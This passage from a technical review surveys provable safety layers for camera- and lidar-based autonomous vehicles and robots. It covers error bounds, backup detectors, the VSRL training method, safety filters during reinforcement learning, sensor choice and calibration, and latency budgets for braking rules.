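The method also requires checking, one step later, whether each bound held, but a car seldom has an obstacle's true position to check against. Huriot and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a learned safety filter's estimate of how safe an action will be with the filter's updated estimate after the next image. Their guarantee therefore applies to the filter's own safety values, which may not match the real danger.

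In one test, the task policy had learned by reinforcement learning to drive a simulated car to goals, past fixed and movable obstacles, using images. These are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Steps the learned filter rated unsafe | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter removed most of the remaining unsafe steps, with a modest further loss in task performance. But both filters eliminated most of the task performance, which makes this approach hard to recommend for a machine that has to do useful work.

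### Planning for better measurements

If the size of the error depends on where the machine is, a planner can choose a route with better visibility. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this by optimising a controller from a model of the machine, without reinforcement learning. A pretrained vision network and a learned projection reduce each camera image to a few measurements, and a fitted smooth function gives the largest expected measurement error in each state.

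The optimiser chooses the route and the controller's reactions together. It computes every state the machine could reach given the detector's errors, and requires all of them to satisfy the constraints. The model also treats each image as one time step old, which accounts for a short processing delay.

The error function needs little data. Fitted to 50 calibration points, it covered the true error at 91.4% of 500 test states. Fitted to 500 points, it covered the true error at 99% of them, and using 1,500 points did not improve coverage further.

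In a simulated car park, a large, almost opaque patch covered the middle of the overhead camera's view, and the planned route kept away from it. The car reached its goal in 98.53% of 750 runs and violated a constraint in 1.6%. A controller that planned as if its measurements were perfect violated a constraint in 6.53%. The proof requires an error function that holds everywhere, and this one failed at about 1% of test states, so a few violations are to be expected.

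Leeman and colleagues also drove a small wheeled robot through an office three times using its own camera, and the robot stayed within the predicted range each time. Computing a plan for 4.5 s of the car's driving took 3.6 s, which is slow for traffic. They leave total occlusion, where the camera gets no useful view, to future work.

### A second check for missed objects

No margin helps with an obstacle the detector misses, so the safety layer needs another source of information about obstacles that shares as little as possible with the main detector. If each misses one obstacle in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000. But if one obstacle in 500 is invisible to both, perhaps because both use lidar and the object reflects almost no laser light, then both miss at least one in 500.

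Bansal and colleagues built such a check from a lidar algorithm that involves no learning. The algorithm compares the points returned by neighbouring beams, one above the other. It treats two points as ground if the line between them is nearly level, and as an obstacle if the line is steep. Geometry then gives the lowest obstacle the algorithm is certain to detect at each distance.

Their safety layer checks each obstacle that this algorithm finds. If the main detector has also reported the obstacle, the safety layer leaves it to the driving software. If not, and the car could hit the obstacle before stopping, the safety layer brakes. A safety layer that checks every action could instead add the obstacles that the main detector did not report to its list. This would reduce misses, but the list would also include any object that either source falsely reports.

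The algorithm's reliable range limits the speed at which a stop is certain:

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the braking deceleration, L the latency and D the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, the limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). That corresponds to a D of only about 21 m, although the lidar had a range of 100 m. Beyond that, the algorithm might miss an obstacle 0.75 m high, the height they used for the back of a saloon car.

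The assumed latency looks too low. In the paper's own measurements, the longest times for obstacle detection and fault handling add up to 48 ms, which would lower the speed limit to 17.4 m/s. The car in the earlier example, which brakes at 6 m/s² and has a total latency of 0.2 s, would have to stay below 14.8 m/s.

Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations with Baidu's Apollo 5.0, an engineered driving system that uses neural networks to detect objects. In a third of them, they deleted the stationary vehicle ahead from the main detector's output. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of an ideal car that braked from the first moment, but collisions were more common than in that ideal case at higher speeds.

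They also tested the algorithm on real lidar recordings from Waymo. Of 98,224 labelled objects in 16 scenes, 7,565 posed a collision risk. Software matched 7,402 of these to detections, and the team inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into pieces.

The result is good, but all the scenes had clear weather, and many of the 7,565 cases are the same objects in successive frames. The test also excluded objects closer than the point where the lowest beam meets the road, which is 6.7 m away according to *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*. The analysis covers only the separation of ground from obstacles. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and nobody has proved that these steps never remove a real obstacle.

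When the detector misses an obstacle, the proof no longer holds. The check restores it for stationary obstacles above a known height, in conditions where the lidar works and at speeds below a known limit. It does not cover a child who runs into the road, although braking would still reduce the impact. A different kind of sensor would help where the lidar fails.

### Slowing down where the view is blocked

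No detector can find a pedestrian completely hidden by a parked lorry, but the safety layer can treat the space behind the lorry as unseen and limit the car's speed accordingly. The formula above applies if D is the length of road that the sensors can see. Where a bend cuts this to 12 m, the car with 6 m/s² braking and 0.2 s latency may drive at no more than 10.9 m/s (39 km/h).

That speed protects only against something stationary. If the rule also allows for anyone who might run out from behind a parked vehicle, the freezing robot problem returns, so designers have to choose which movements by hidden people or objects the rule should cover.

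### Monitors for unfamiliar input

A monitor uses the detector's input or internal signals to estimate whether the detector's output is reliable. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for lidar detectors that works without retraining the detector. It summarises the network's internal activity with five statistics per channel and looks for patterns over several frames that tend to accompany missed objects. On the nuScenes driving data, it recognised failures better than an otherwise identical monitor that used single frames.

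A monitor that relies on the detector's own signals may miss the same objects the detector does. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore uses a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and trains the monitor to predict directly whether the detector has missed a safety-critical object such as a person.

Another approach is to treat any unfamiliar situation as dangerous. Huriot and colleagues describe a latent safety filter that uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for unfamiliarity and steers the machine away from anything beyond it. They object that this can keep a machine out of places that are new but harmless. The filter can also treat a dangerous situation as safe, because a detector can miss a person in an ordinary scene.

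In the stopped-car scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, 14 consecutive misses by the detector lead to a crash, so the monitor must raise an alarm in fewer than 14 frames to be useful.

False alarms are the harder problem. Suppose a detector misses an important object in one frame in 1,000, and a monitor catches 90% of those misses but also raises an alarm in 5% of good frames. In 100,000 frames, the monitor catches 90 misses and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. At ten frames a second, it raises an average of one false alarm every two seconds.

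Such a monitor cannot be allowed to trigger emergency braking, but it can reasonably make the car slow down or keep a longer gap, especially if designers require several alarms in quick succession. If an alarm indicates only that the detector may have missed an object, the safety rule has no position to use, so the machine has to become more cautious in every direction.

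## Training the policy with the safety layer in place

A safety layer can correct a trained policy or run during training. During training, each intervention affects what the policy learns as well as the machine's next movement. Hunt and colleagues built Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), the first system of this kind that works from images, with an object detector, a proved safety rule and a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

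### How VSRL works

To train the detector, the designers supply only one picture of each object that matters for safety and one picture of the background. Software flips and rotates the objects and pastes them onto the background in random places, making new training images for every batch. Nobody has to label the images, because the software sets each object's position. For each point on a grid, the trained network estimates the probability that the point is the centre of an object of a given class. VSRL reports an object wherever this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring point has a higher probability.

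Like the braking rule, the safety rule comes from a model proved in KeYmaera X. At each step, VSRL runs the detector and applies the rule to the detected positions. If the rule forbids the proposed action, VSRL picks one of the allowed actions uniformly at random. The policy receives the whole image, so it can learn to collect objects that the detector was never trained to find.

### The two theorems

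VSRL's safety theorem guarantees that every state VSRL reaches during and after training is safe if the four assumptions listed with the braking rule hold. These assumptions concern the detector, the available actions and the models of motion and control.

"Safe" here refers to the detected positions. The paper's worked example adds a margin so that the result also holds for the true positions. Each detected position may be off by up to ε/2, and the rule keeps detected positions more than ε apart, so the true positions cannot coincide. The assumption about the detector still fails if it misses an object.

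The assumption about motion is also demanding for a real camera, because Hunt and colleagues require each *detected* state to follow from the previous one according to the model. Suppose the error bound is 0.5 m, and the detector places a parked van 0.5 m too far away in one frame and 0.5 m too near in the next. Both errors are within the bound, but the van seems to have moved 1 m in a tenth of a second, which is impossible under any model of a parked van. The theorem then no longer applies, even though the car may be safe. Mitsch and colleagues' proof for ground robots avoids this problem because it is about the true position and treats the measurement as a separate quantity.

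The second theorem is that a learning algorithm that finds the highest-reward policy in the ordinary environment will find the highest-reward safe policy with VSRL. The proof treats the simulator and the safety layer together as a new environment in which no action is unsafe. A safe policy earns the same reward in both environments, since the layer never changes its actions. Every policy in the new environment also behaves the same as some safe policy in the old one. For example, if a policy picks two allowed actions 50% and 10% of the time and forbidden actions the other 40%, the layer splits that 40% evenly between the allowed actions. The machine then behaves as if a safe policy had picked them 70% and 30% of the time. The highest reward in the new environment is therefore the highest that any safe policy can earn.

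"Safe" in this theorem means allowed by the rule, so a rule that forbids harmless actions may exclude the best policy. The proof also assumes that an algorithm that succeeds in the old environment will succeed in the new one, which does not follow.

### Results on four simulated tasks

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), running without a safety layer. These are medians over at least four training runs:

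| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect X's and avoid O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control behind another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clear up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

VSRL took no unsafe actions and lost almost no reward. On cruise control, it earned far more reward, probably because driving safely also earns high reward there.

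The last task tests whether the layer stops a policy from profiting by unsafe behaviour. The policy earns reward for each mess it picks up. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes appear, so a collision creates more reward to collect. VSRL blocks this because its rule ignores reward. But the policies trained with and without the layer both ended with a negative reward, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that both struggled to learn the task. The policy without the layer evidently never learned to gain much reward from collisions, so the experiment is a weak test of the layer against a policy that has.

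The detector's task was also easy, because the objects never changed size and the designers had trained it on pictures of those same objects. The results show that the method works when the assumption about the detector holds, but not how often that assumption would hold on a road.

IBM's patent *Formally safe symbolic reinforcement learning on visual inputs* describes a similar idea without the proof or the model of the environment. An expert writes rules such as "don't move left if a car is close on your left", and software finds the objects by matching them to stored pictures. In a game based on the Road Runner cartoons, a rule forbids the bird from moving right when the coyote is less than 31 units to its right and less than 6 units away vertically. If the coyote is 30 units to the right and 5 units away vertically, the bird can move only left, up or down. One version assumes the worst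 movement seen so far and checks a single step ahead. This may be enough for a game character that can stop at once, but not for a car.

### What later work has relaxed

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the second theorem stronger support. Its result requires a learning algorithm that converges in every environment with bounded rewards and unchanging dynamics, which includes the filtered environment. The safety filter must also be perfect, meaning that it changes an action only if the action would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. If a policy's reward is then within some margin of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within the same margin of the best policy that never leaves the safe set. This holds only if the same filter stays on after training.

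Nobody can compute a perfect filter for most machines, so Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated wheeled robot. One used a neural network's estimate of which states are safe. The other was a predictive filter with a learned fallback that had to bring the robot to a stop. Over five training runs on each of two tasks, the predictive filter had no violations. The neural estimate allowed some, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of unfiltered training. When the robot had to circle quickly inside a walled square, training with the predictive filter was faster and ended with a higher reward, plausibly because the robot didn't lose time hitting walls.

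The work of Feng et al. and Hamel-De le Court et al., described earlier, relaxes the assumption about motion. Perception contracts let the error bound vary with conditions. The requirement that the detector misses nothing has been much harder to remove. The lidar check by Bansal et al. removes it only for some stationary obstacles. Oh et al. assume that the filter knows the state. Krasowski et al. conclude that a provably safe system also needs verified perception.

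### With or without the layer during training

Designers can train the policy without the layer and add the layer at deployment. This keeps training fast and lets the policy learn from its mistakes, but it is practical only in a simulator. Designers can instead train with the layer on, with or without penalizing the policy each time the layer intervenes.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared these options in *Safety Filtering While Training*, using a small drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so a perfect flight would have broken the limits. They trained the policy with PPO and used a predictive filter. In the guarded runs, each episode also started from a state that the filter had verified as safe. The penalty was a weight multiplied by the squared difference between the proposed and corrected actions.

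In simulation, with a highest possible reward of 250, the averages were:

| Filter in training | Penalty weight | Reward with filter | Reward after removing filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | none | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Off | 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| On | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| On | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| On | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
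| On | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The last column is the strongest evidence for keeping the filter on. The few remaining violations occurred because the team had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. With the filter on, the best guarded policy's final reward was only 2% higher than the best unguarded one's, well within the spread between runs. The guarded policies needed fewer training steps, but each step took about five times as long.

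The team then flew a real drone five times with each policy. A policy trained in simulation with the filter and a weight of 1 scored 316 out of 375. Policies trained without the filter scored 264 with no penalty and 312 with a penalty for violations. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the tests used no detector.

### Which action gets the credit

Suppose a policy proposes to accelerate towards the van, the safety layer brakes instead, and the car stops safely. The learner now has to assign the resulting reward to an action. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to do it:

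- Credit the proposed action, accelerating, with what happened.
- Credit the proposed action, but subtract a penalty for the intervention.
- Credit the executed action, braking.
- Record both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

Crediting the outcome to the proposed action accurately records what that proposal leads to while the safety layer is on. This suits on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which are designed for data from the current policy. If the outcome is credited to the executed action instead, the data accurately show the effect of braking, even though the policy may never have chosen to brake. Off-policy algorithms can learn from such data, but they get no evidence about accelerating near the van, so an overestimate of its value can persist.

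Krasowski and colleagues tested these options on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning settings with ten runs each. All versions with the safety layer were safe, while those without it still broke the rules after training had settled. On the drone, penalising the proposed action gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the layer replaced a forbidden action with a random allowed one or the nearest allowed one. Crediting the executed action helped with nearest-action correction but hurt with random replacement, probably because a random action is further from what the policy would have chosen.

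Random replacement also did better on average than nearest-action correction. The nearest allowed action lies at the edge of what the rule permits, and Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left very few allowed actions in the next step. However, the comparison covered only two small balancing tasks with known states. On a road, random steering and braking would alarm people nearby, so a fixed fallback with a penalty is the better starting point. It was also among the best methods in the comparison.

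### Why a policy may come to depend on the layer

In the drone table, the policy trained with the filter and a weight of 0.1 scored 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it, because it had learned to fly only with the filter in place.

This happens because interventions can remove the penalty for bad proposals. If the layer always brakes near the van, proposing to accelerate or hold speed leads to the same braking and the same reward as proposing to brake, so the policy has no incentive to learn to brake. Hunt and colleagues chose random replacement partly to avoid this, arguing that the unpredictable outcome would teach the policy to stay away from forbidden actions. Unpredictability alone does not lower the expected reward, but a random allowed action is usually worse than the best one, so the policy can still earn more by proposing the best action. This incentive disappears when full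 braking is the only allowed action, because the "random" replacement is then always the same.

A penalty restores the incentive everywhere. With a penalty weight of 10, the drone's average reward was the same with and without the filter, although the spread between flights rose from 14 to 50. Every policy still broke the limits once the filter was off. A weight of 100 made the policy too cautious and lowered its reward.

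Oh and colleagues' theorem permits a policy to depend on the filter if the filter always stays on, but the filter is effectively off whenever the detector misses an object. A policy that has always relied on the filter to brake will probably not brake for a missed van by itself, so training with the filter can remove the only protection left when the detector fails. Designers can check for this by deleting objects from the detector's output in simulation and counting how often the policy still avoids them.

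If the detector has blind spots, penalizing interventions can also lead a policy to keep obstacles inside them, where they don't trigger the safety layer. Krasowski and colleagues warn in general terms that a policy may exploit the penalty. Neither their experiments nor the drone study used a detector that could miss obstacles, so they could not have revealed this use of blind spots.

### Corrections and unfamiliar states

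A policy trained without the safety layer has learned how the machine responds to the policy's own actions. When the layer changes those actions, the machine may end up in situations the policy rarely encountered in training, such as hovering at the edge of the permitted area. In the drone table, adding the filter to the first policy cut its reward from 222.1 to 200.2, and the drone also chattered against the limits.

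Training with the layer on solves that problem, but the policy never experiences unsafe states, so it gets no practice at recovering from them. If a detection error or a slippery road takes the machine outside the safe set, the proof no longer applies and the policy has no experience to draw on. IBM's patent raises this concern and suggests that penalties might help the policy avoid dangers that the expert forgot to include in the rules. Designers can address the problem more directly by starting some simulated episodes outside the safe set with the layer switched off, but they should not run those episodes on the real machine.

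### Two driving studies from 2026

A policy can be penalized for unsafe actions even when no safety filter intervenes. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) calculated how far each action satisfied or broke a control barrier function's condition, and used the result as a training signal. Actions that broke the condition received a penalty that grew with the violation, up to a fixed maximum, while those that satisfied it received none. After training, the policies ran without a filter.

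Tests of the barrier-based reward used a simulated junction with small vehicles that moved at up to 1 m/s and shared their positions by radio, so there was no detector. Each test scored one point for every vehicle that reached its exit, minus one for every collision, with a small deduction for rough driving. Averaged over all the settings tried, the barrier-based reward scored 7.2, compared with −2.3 for a penalty based on time to collision and −2.8 for one based on distance.

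Those averages exaggerate the advantage, because the two older methods have more settings and many of the combinations were poor. With the best setting for each method, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5. The new method's main advantage is therefore that it is easier to tune. Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how strongly a filter would have corrected the best policies, and their measure was 1.3% for the barrier-based reward, 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance. Low correction is a good sign for a policy that will later run with a filter, but it does not make the policy safe without one. The score does not establish safety either, since an 8 could mean eight exits and no collisions or eleven exits and three collisions.

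In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a real driverless ground vehicle, with the safety layer on throughout. The policy first learned by imitation from 24 drives in which a person steered around an obstacle, 12 times on each side. Reinforcement learning then refined it on two new layouts. The policy proposes a nearby point to drive to, and a predictive filter with barrier functions checks the path and corrects the point if necessary.

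They address the credit problem by assigning credit for reward and for interventions separately. The networks that estimate future reward credit it to the executed action. Another network attributes interventions to the *proposed* action, including interventions several steps later, since a poor choice of speed or position may not need correcting until then. The policy learns to earn reward, copy the filter's corrections and avoid future interventions. The last two goals have less influence as interventions become rarer.

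These additions made a large difference in simulation. With the filter off, the imitation policy completed 70% of its test drives safely. Reinforcement learning from task rewards alone lowered this to 42%, and when the filter was on, it had to correct 37% of that policy's actions. A safety layer can evidently protect a policy even as the policy's own driving gets worse. The full method reached 100%, and the filter corrected 0.72% of its actions.

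On the vehicle, Li and colleagues ran 20 trials per task. The learned policies again drove without the filter, although a conventional controller still steered the vehicle to each proposed point:

| Controller | One side blocked | Figure of eight | Corner not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Standard online reinforcement learning | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 95% |
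| Filter's own controller, no learned policy | 100% | 95% | 85% |

The full method improves greatly on imitation, but it beats standard online learning by only one or two trials per task, too few to settle which is better. On the blocked layout, the filter corrected 0.68% of the full method's actions, compared with 4.31% for imitation.

In the bottom row, the filter's own controller hit an obstacle on the unfamiliar corner. The safety theorem holds only if the filter finds a solution at every step and the vehicle moves as predicted, apart from a bounded shortfall e in the barrier condition. If the barrier function may shrink to a fraction ρ of its value in each step, the shortfalls can add up to e/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and a shortfall of 1 cm per step, the vehicle could end up 10 cm inside the forbidden zone. The theorem also covers only the moments when the filter checks the state, and it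 assumes that the measured obstacle positions are correct.

### Training that only lowers the expected cost

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained policies without a safety layer. They used five algorithms designed to keep the expected cost below a limit, and trained on 5,000 recorded traffic scenes from each of the Waymo and nuPlan collections. A simulator replayed the scenes and let the other vehicles react. Each time step in which the vehicle collided or was off the road added 2 points to the cost.

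Each policy also received the output of a network that predicts how many steps remain before the next violation. On 1,000 new Waymo scenes, the prediction raised the share of completed drives for four of the five algorithms. The average cost per scene ranged from 1.15 to 2.61 without the prediction and from 1.22 to 1.60 with it. Replaying the recorded human drives gave a cost of 0.16. The nuPlan results were mixed, and for one algorithm the prediction more than doubled the cost, from 2.49 to 5.17.

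The prediction helped when the simulated lidar was noisy. For one algorithm, slight random noise raised the average cost from about 2 to more than 10, but with the prediction it stayed below 3. A policy that uses the prediction should therefore need fewer corrections from a safety layer when the sensors are poor. The prediction alone still leaves many failures. The most successful policy on the Waymo scenes completed 93% of its drives but left the road in 9% of scenes, with no run-time check to stop it.

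## Choosing sensors, computers and actuators

The braking rule uses a gap, a speed, a braking strength and a response time. All four depend on hardware, so a team should know its rule before it buys sensors, computers or brakes. Any hardware figure below without a citation is a realistic assumption.

### What each sensor contributes

| Sensor | What it measures | How it fails | What it supplies to the rule |
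|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction | Glare, darkness, fog, a dirty lens | The object's class and direction, and an estimate of its distance |
| Lidar | Distance, from the echo of a laser pulse | Smoke, fog, spray, very dark or mirror-like surfaces | The gap d |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed, from a radio echo | Poor angular detail, stray echoes from metal, weak echoes from people | The other vehicle's speed, and a second measurement of d |
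| Depth camera | Distance at each pixel, over a few metres | Sunlight, glass, blank walls | The gap for a robot arm or indoor robot |
| Wheel and joint sensors | Rotation | Slipping wheels, worn tyres, bending links | The machine's own speed v and position |

A lidar pulse takes 140 billionths of a second to reach a van 21 m ahead and return. A timing error of one billionth of a second changes the measured distance by 15 cm. The gaps between beams also grow with distance. Neighbouring beams separated by 0.2° are 17 cm apart at 50 m, so a thin pole can fit between them.

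Radar can measure speed from a single reading because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. At 77 GHz, a usual frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 15 m/s raises it by 7.7 kHz. But this gives only the speed along the line of sight, which is zero for a pedestrian crossing at right angles. Radar also measures direction imprecisely. An error of 4° at 50 m is 3.5 m, about the width of a lane, so a stationary echo might come from a stopped car or a sign beside the road.

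Many depth cameras compare two images taken from slightly different positions. Their depth error grows with the square of the distance. With lenses 5 cm apart, a focal length of 640 pixels and a matching error of 0.2 pixels, the depth error is about 6 mm at 1 m, which is fine for an arm at a workbench. At 4 m it is 10 cm, which is poor for a robot crossing a warehouse.

The machine's own speed should be measured more carefully than it usually is, because the rule squares it. A wheel that slips under braking turns more slowly than the car moves, so a wheel sensor reads too low. If it reads 15 m/s when the car is moving at 15.8 m/s, the braking distance is 20.8 m instead of the calculated 18.75 m. That error is about four times the ε of 0.5 m used for the van. An accelerometer helps because it doesn't depend on the tyres, but its speed estimate drifts within seconds or minutes.

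### Calibration

Calibration determines each sensor's position and orientation. An angular error shifts an object's apparent position sideways by the object's distance times the tangent of the error. At 50 m, the shift is 9 cm for an error of 0.1°, 44 cm for 0.5° and 87 cm for 1°. With a 1° error, software that combines a camera's "pedestrian" box with lidar points may use points from a hedge behind the pedestrian and assign the hedge's distance to the pedestrian.

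Tilt errors are worse for a camera that works without lidar. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road and estimates distance from the point where an object meets the ground. A tilt error of 0.1° can make an object 50 m away appear to be 53.1 m away. Even the van at 21 m would appear 0.53 m too far away, which exceeds the error bound.

The sensors' clocks also need calibrating. If the camera and lidar clocks differ by 50 ms, a car travelling at 15 m/s moves 0.75 m between two readings that the software treats as simultaneous. A team should check alignment while the machine is in use, for instance by testing whether edges in the lidar data still fall on edges in the image. It should also repeat the full calibration after the machine has been knocked or its windscreen replaced.

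### Are cameras enough?

For nearly two decades, engineers agreed that a driverless car needed several kinds of sensor to compensate for one another's weaknesses. Tesla broke with this view in 2016, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* recounts. The company dropped radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek (2026).

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued for using only cameras in an April 2025 investor call, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network, and a Tesla drives with cameras and a digital one, so he expects the same strengths and weaknesses. He also said a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo car. New India Abroad (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, as saying, "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI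 problem." He argues that the cameras already capture enough information and that the difficulty is extracting it.

Musk has gone further and claimed that lidar and radar make cars less safe through "sensor contention" (Electrek, 2025), because the software has to decide which sensor to rely on when two disagree. The concern has some merit. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses fewer obstacles, as with the lidar check, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. A car that brakes only when both report one has few false alarms, but if each sensor independently misses one obstacle in 100, the car misses almost two in 100, more than with one sensor alone. Sensors therefore need to be combined carefully, but contention doesn't mean that adding a second one must make a car less safe.

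Waymo argues that no single sensor can do the whole job. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* assigns geometry to lidar, signs and traffic-light colours to cameras, and velocity to radar, which also works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that visibility was far better with all three than when Waymo left any out during training. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Electrek that each of six hardware generations had drastically cut the price.

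There is a lot of evidence on each side, but it is indirect. Waymo's cars used several kinds of sensor for all of their 200 million driverless miles, and Thirumalai gave no figures for the comparison in training. Tesla has billions of miles with a driver supervising. *Article 39*, a Tesla submission to European regulators, reports that its policy, which learned by imitating human driving, had 40–69% fewer major collisions than Teslas driven by people with active safety features on. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for weather, lighting or traffic density. It also reports over 230,000 tests of particular road features in six European cities, in varied weather and light, without a safety-critical event.

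Those figures describe cameras plus an attentive human, so they are weak evidence about cameras alone. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman finds that none of the headline claims in an earlier Tesla safety report, such as seven times fewer minor collisions, holds up.

The most specific evidence against relying on cameras is *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in Teslas using the supervised driving system. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software did not detect that conditions such as glare or airborne dust had impaired its cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded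 that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA has since widened the investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures their relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A designer would need the same numbers to set ε and a speed limit for each condition.

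None of this settles whether a camera-only car could eventually drive more safely than people do, and Axios makes the same reservation about Waymo's experience. But a safety layer only needs distances with a known error bound throughout the operational design domain. For a driverless car at road speed, a sensor that measures distance directly seems well worth its price. A slow indoor robot that can stop within a few centimetres has less need of one.

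### The Zoox smoke recall

Poor visibility can still be a problem for vehicles with several kinds of sensors. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, fits its vehicles with cameras, lidar and radar. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had yet put out cones. It drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed, and nobody was hurt.

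Zoox recalled the software on all 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The company found no other event of this kind and released an update on July 15. The report leaves the cause field blank and names no sensor. The remedy changed only the software, so the sensor data probably contained enough information to recognise the smoke.

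Other companies' cars have had related problems. CNA's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* describes a letter in which Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told developers that robotaxis had failed to respond to smoke, fire, flares and traffic cones.

Smoke can make a safety rule fail by hiding an obstacle, or by reflecting laser light and looking like a wall, which causes needless braking. The software therefore has to estimate how far away the sensors can currently detect obstacles and slow the car to match. If the detector finds no objects, that is evidence of a clear path only within that distance.

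### From exposure to brake pressure

For a car at 15 m/s, a plausible latency budget is:

| Stage | Assumed time (ms) | Distance travelled (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera exposure and readout | 30 | 0.45 |
| Transfer and image processing | 20 | 0.30 |
| Object detector | 40 | 0.60 |
| Tracking and combining sensors | 10 | 0.15 |
| Task policy | 20 | 0.30 |
| Safety layer | 10 | 0.15 |
| Message to the brake controller | 20 | 0.30 |
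| Build-up of brake pressure | 150 | 2.25 |
| Total | 300 | 4.50 |

The figure for the safety layer is close to the 9.2 ms that Yoo and colleagues measured for their camera-only filter. Brake response times vary widely, and here the brakes account for half the total. Making the detector four times faster would save 0.45 m, while brakes that responded in 100 ms would save 0.75 m. The car starts to slow while the pressure builds, so counting all 150 ms as delay is a cautious estimate.

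A team should plan for the longest time each stage can take, because an average hides the slow cycles. If the detector usually needs 40 ms but occasionally needs 140 ms, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels another 1.5 m during a slow cycle.

To include latency, the rule has to start from where the car will be when the new command takes effect. Let s_L be the distance the car covers during the latency L, and v_L its speed at the end of it, both calculated from commands already sent. The rule becomes

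d − ε > s_L + v_L·T + aT²/2 + (v_L + aT)²/(2B).

At a steady speed, s_L is simply vL and v_L is v. The road surface enters through B. Braking from 15 m/s takes 18.75 m at 6 m/s², but 32.1 m on a wet road that allows only 3.5 m/s². With T = 0.1 s, ε = 0.5 m and a proposal to hold speed, the car needs these gaps:

| Road | Latency (s) | Travel during latency (m) | Travel in the interval (m) | Braking (m) | Gap needed, including ε (m) |
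|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 18.75 | 20.75 |
| Dry | 0.3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 18.75 | 25.25 |
| Wet | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 32.14 | 34.14 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 32.14 | 38.64 |

When the van is 21 m ahead on a dry road, the car is already too close to stop in time, but a rule that ignored latency would still let it hold its speed. Even if the next command is full braking, the car travels 4.5 m before slowing and has 16.5 m left, so it hits the van at 5.2 m/s. On the wet road it hits the van at 10.5 m/s.

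The better remedy is to drive more slowly in the wet. At 11.8 m/s (43 km/h), the wet-road car needs the same 25.25 m as the dry-road car at 15 m/s. The speed formula given with the lidar check also applies in smoke. If the sensors reach only 10 m, the maximum speed is 9.3 m/s in the dry and 7.4 m/s in the wet. These limits allow only for stationary obstacles.

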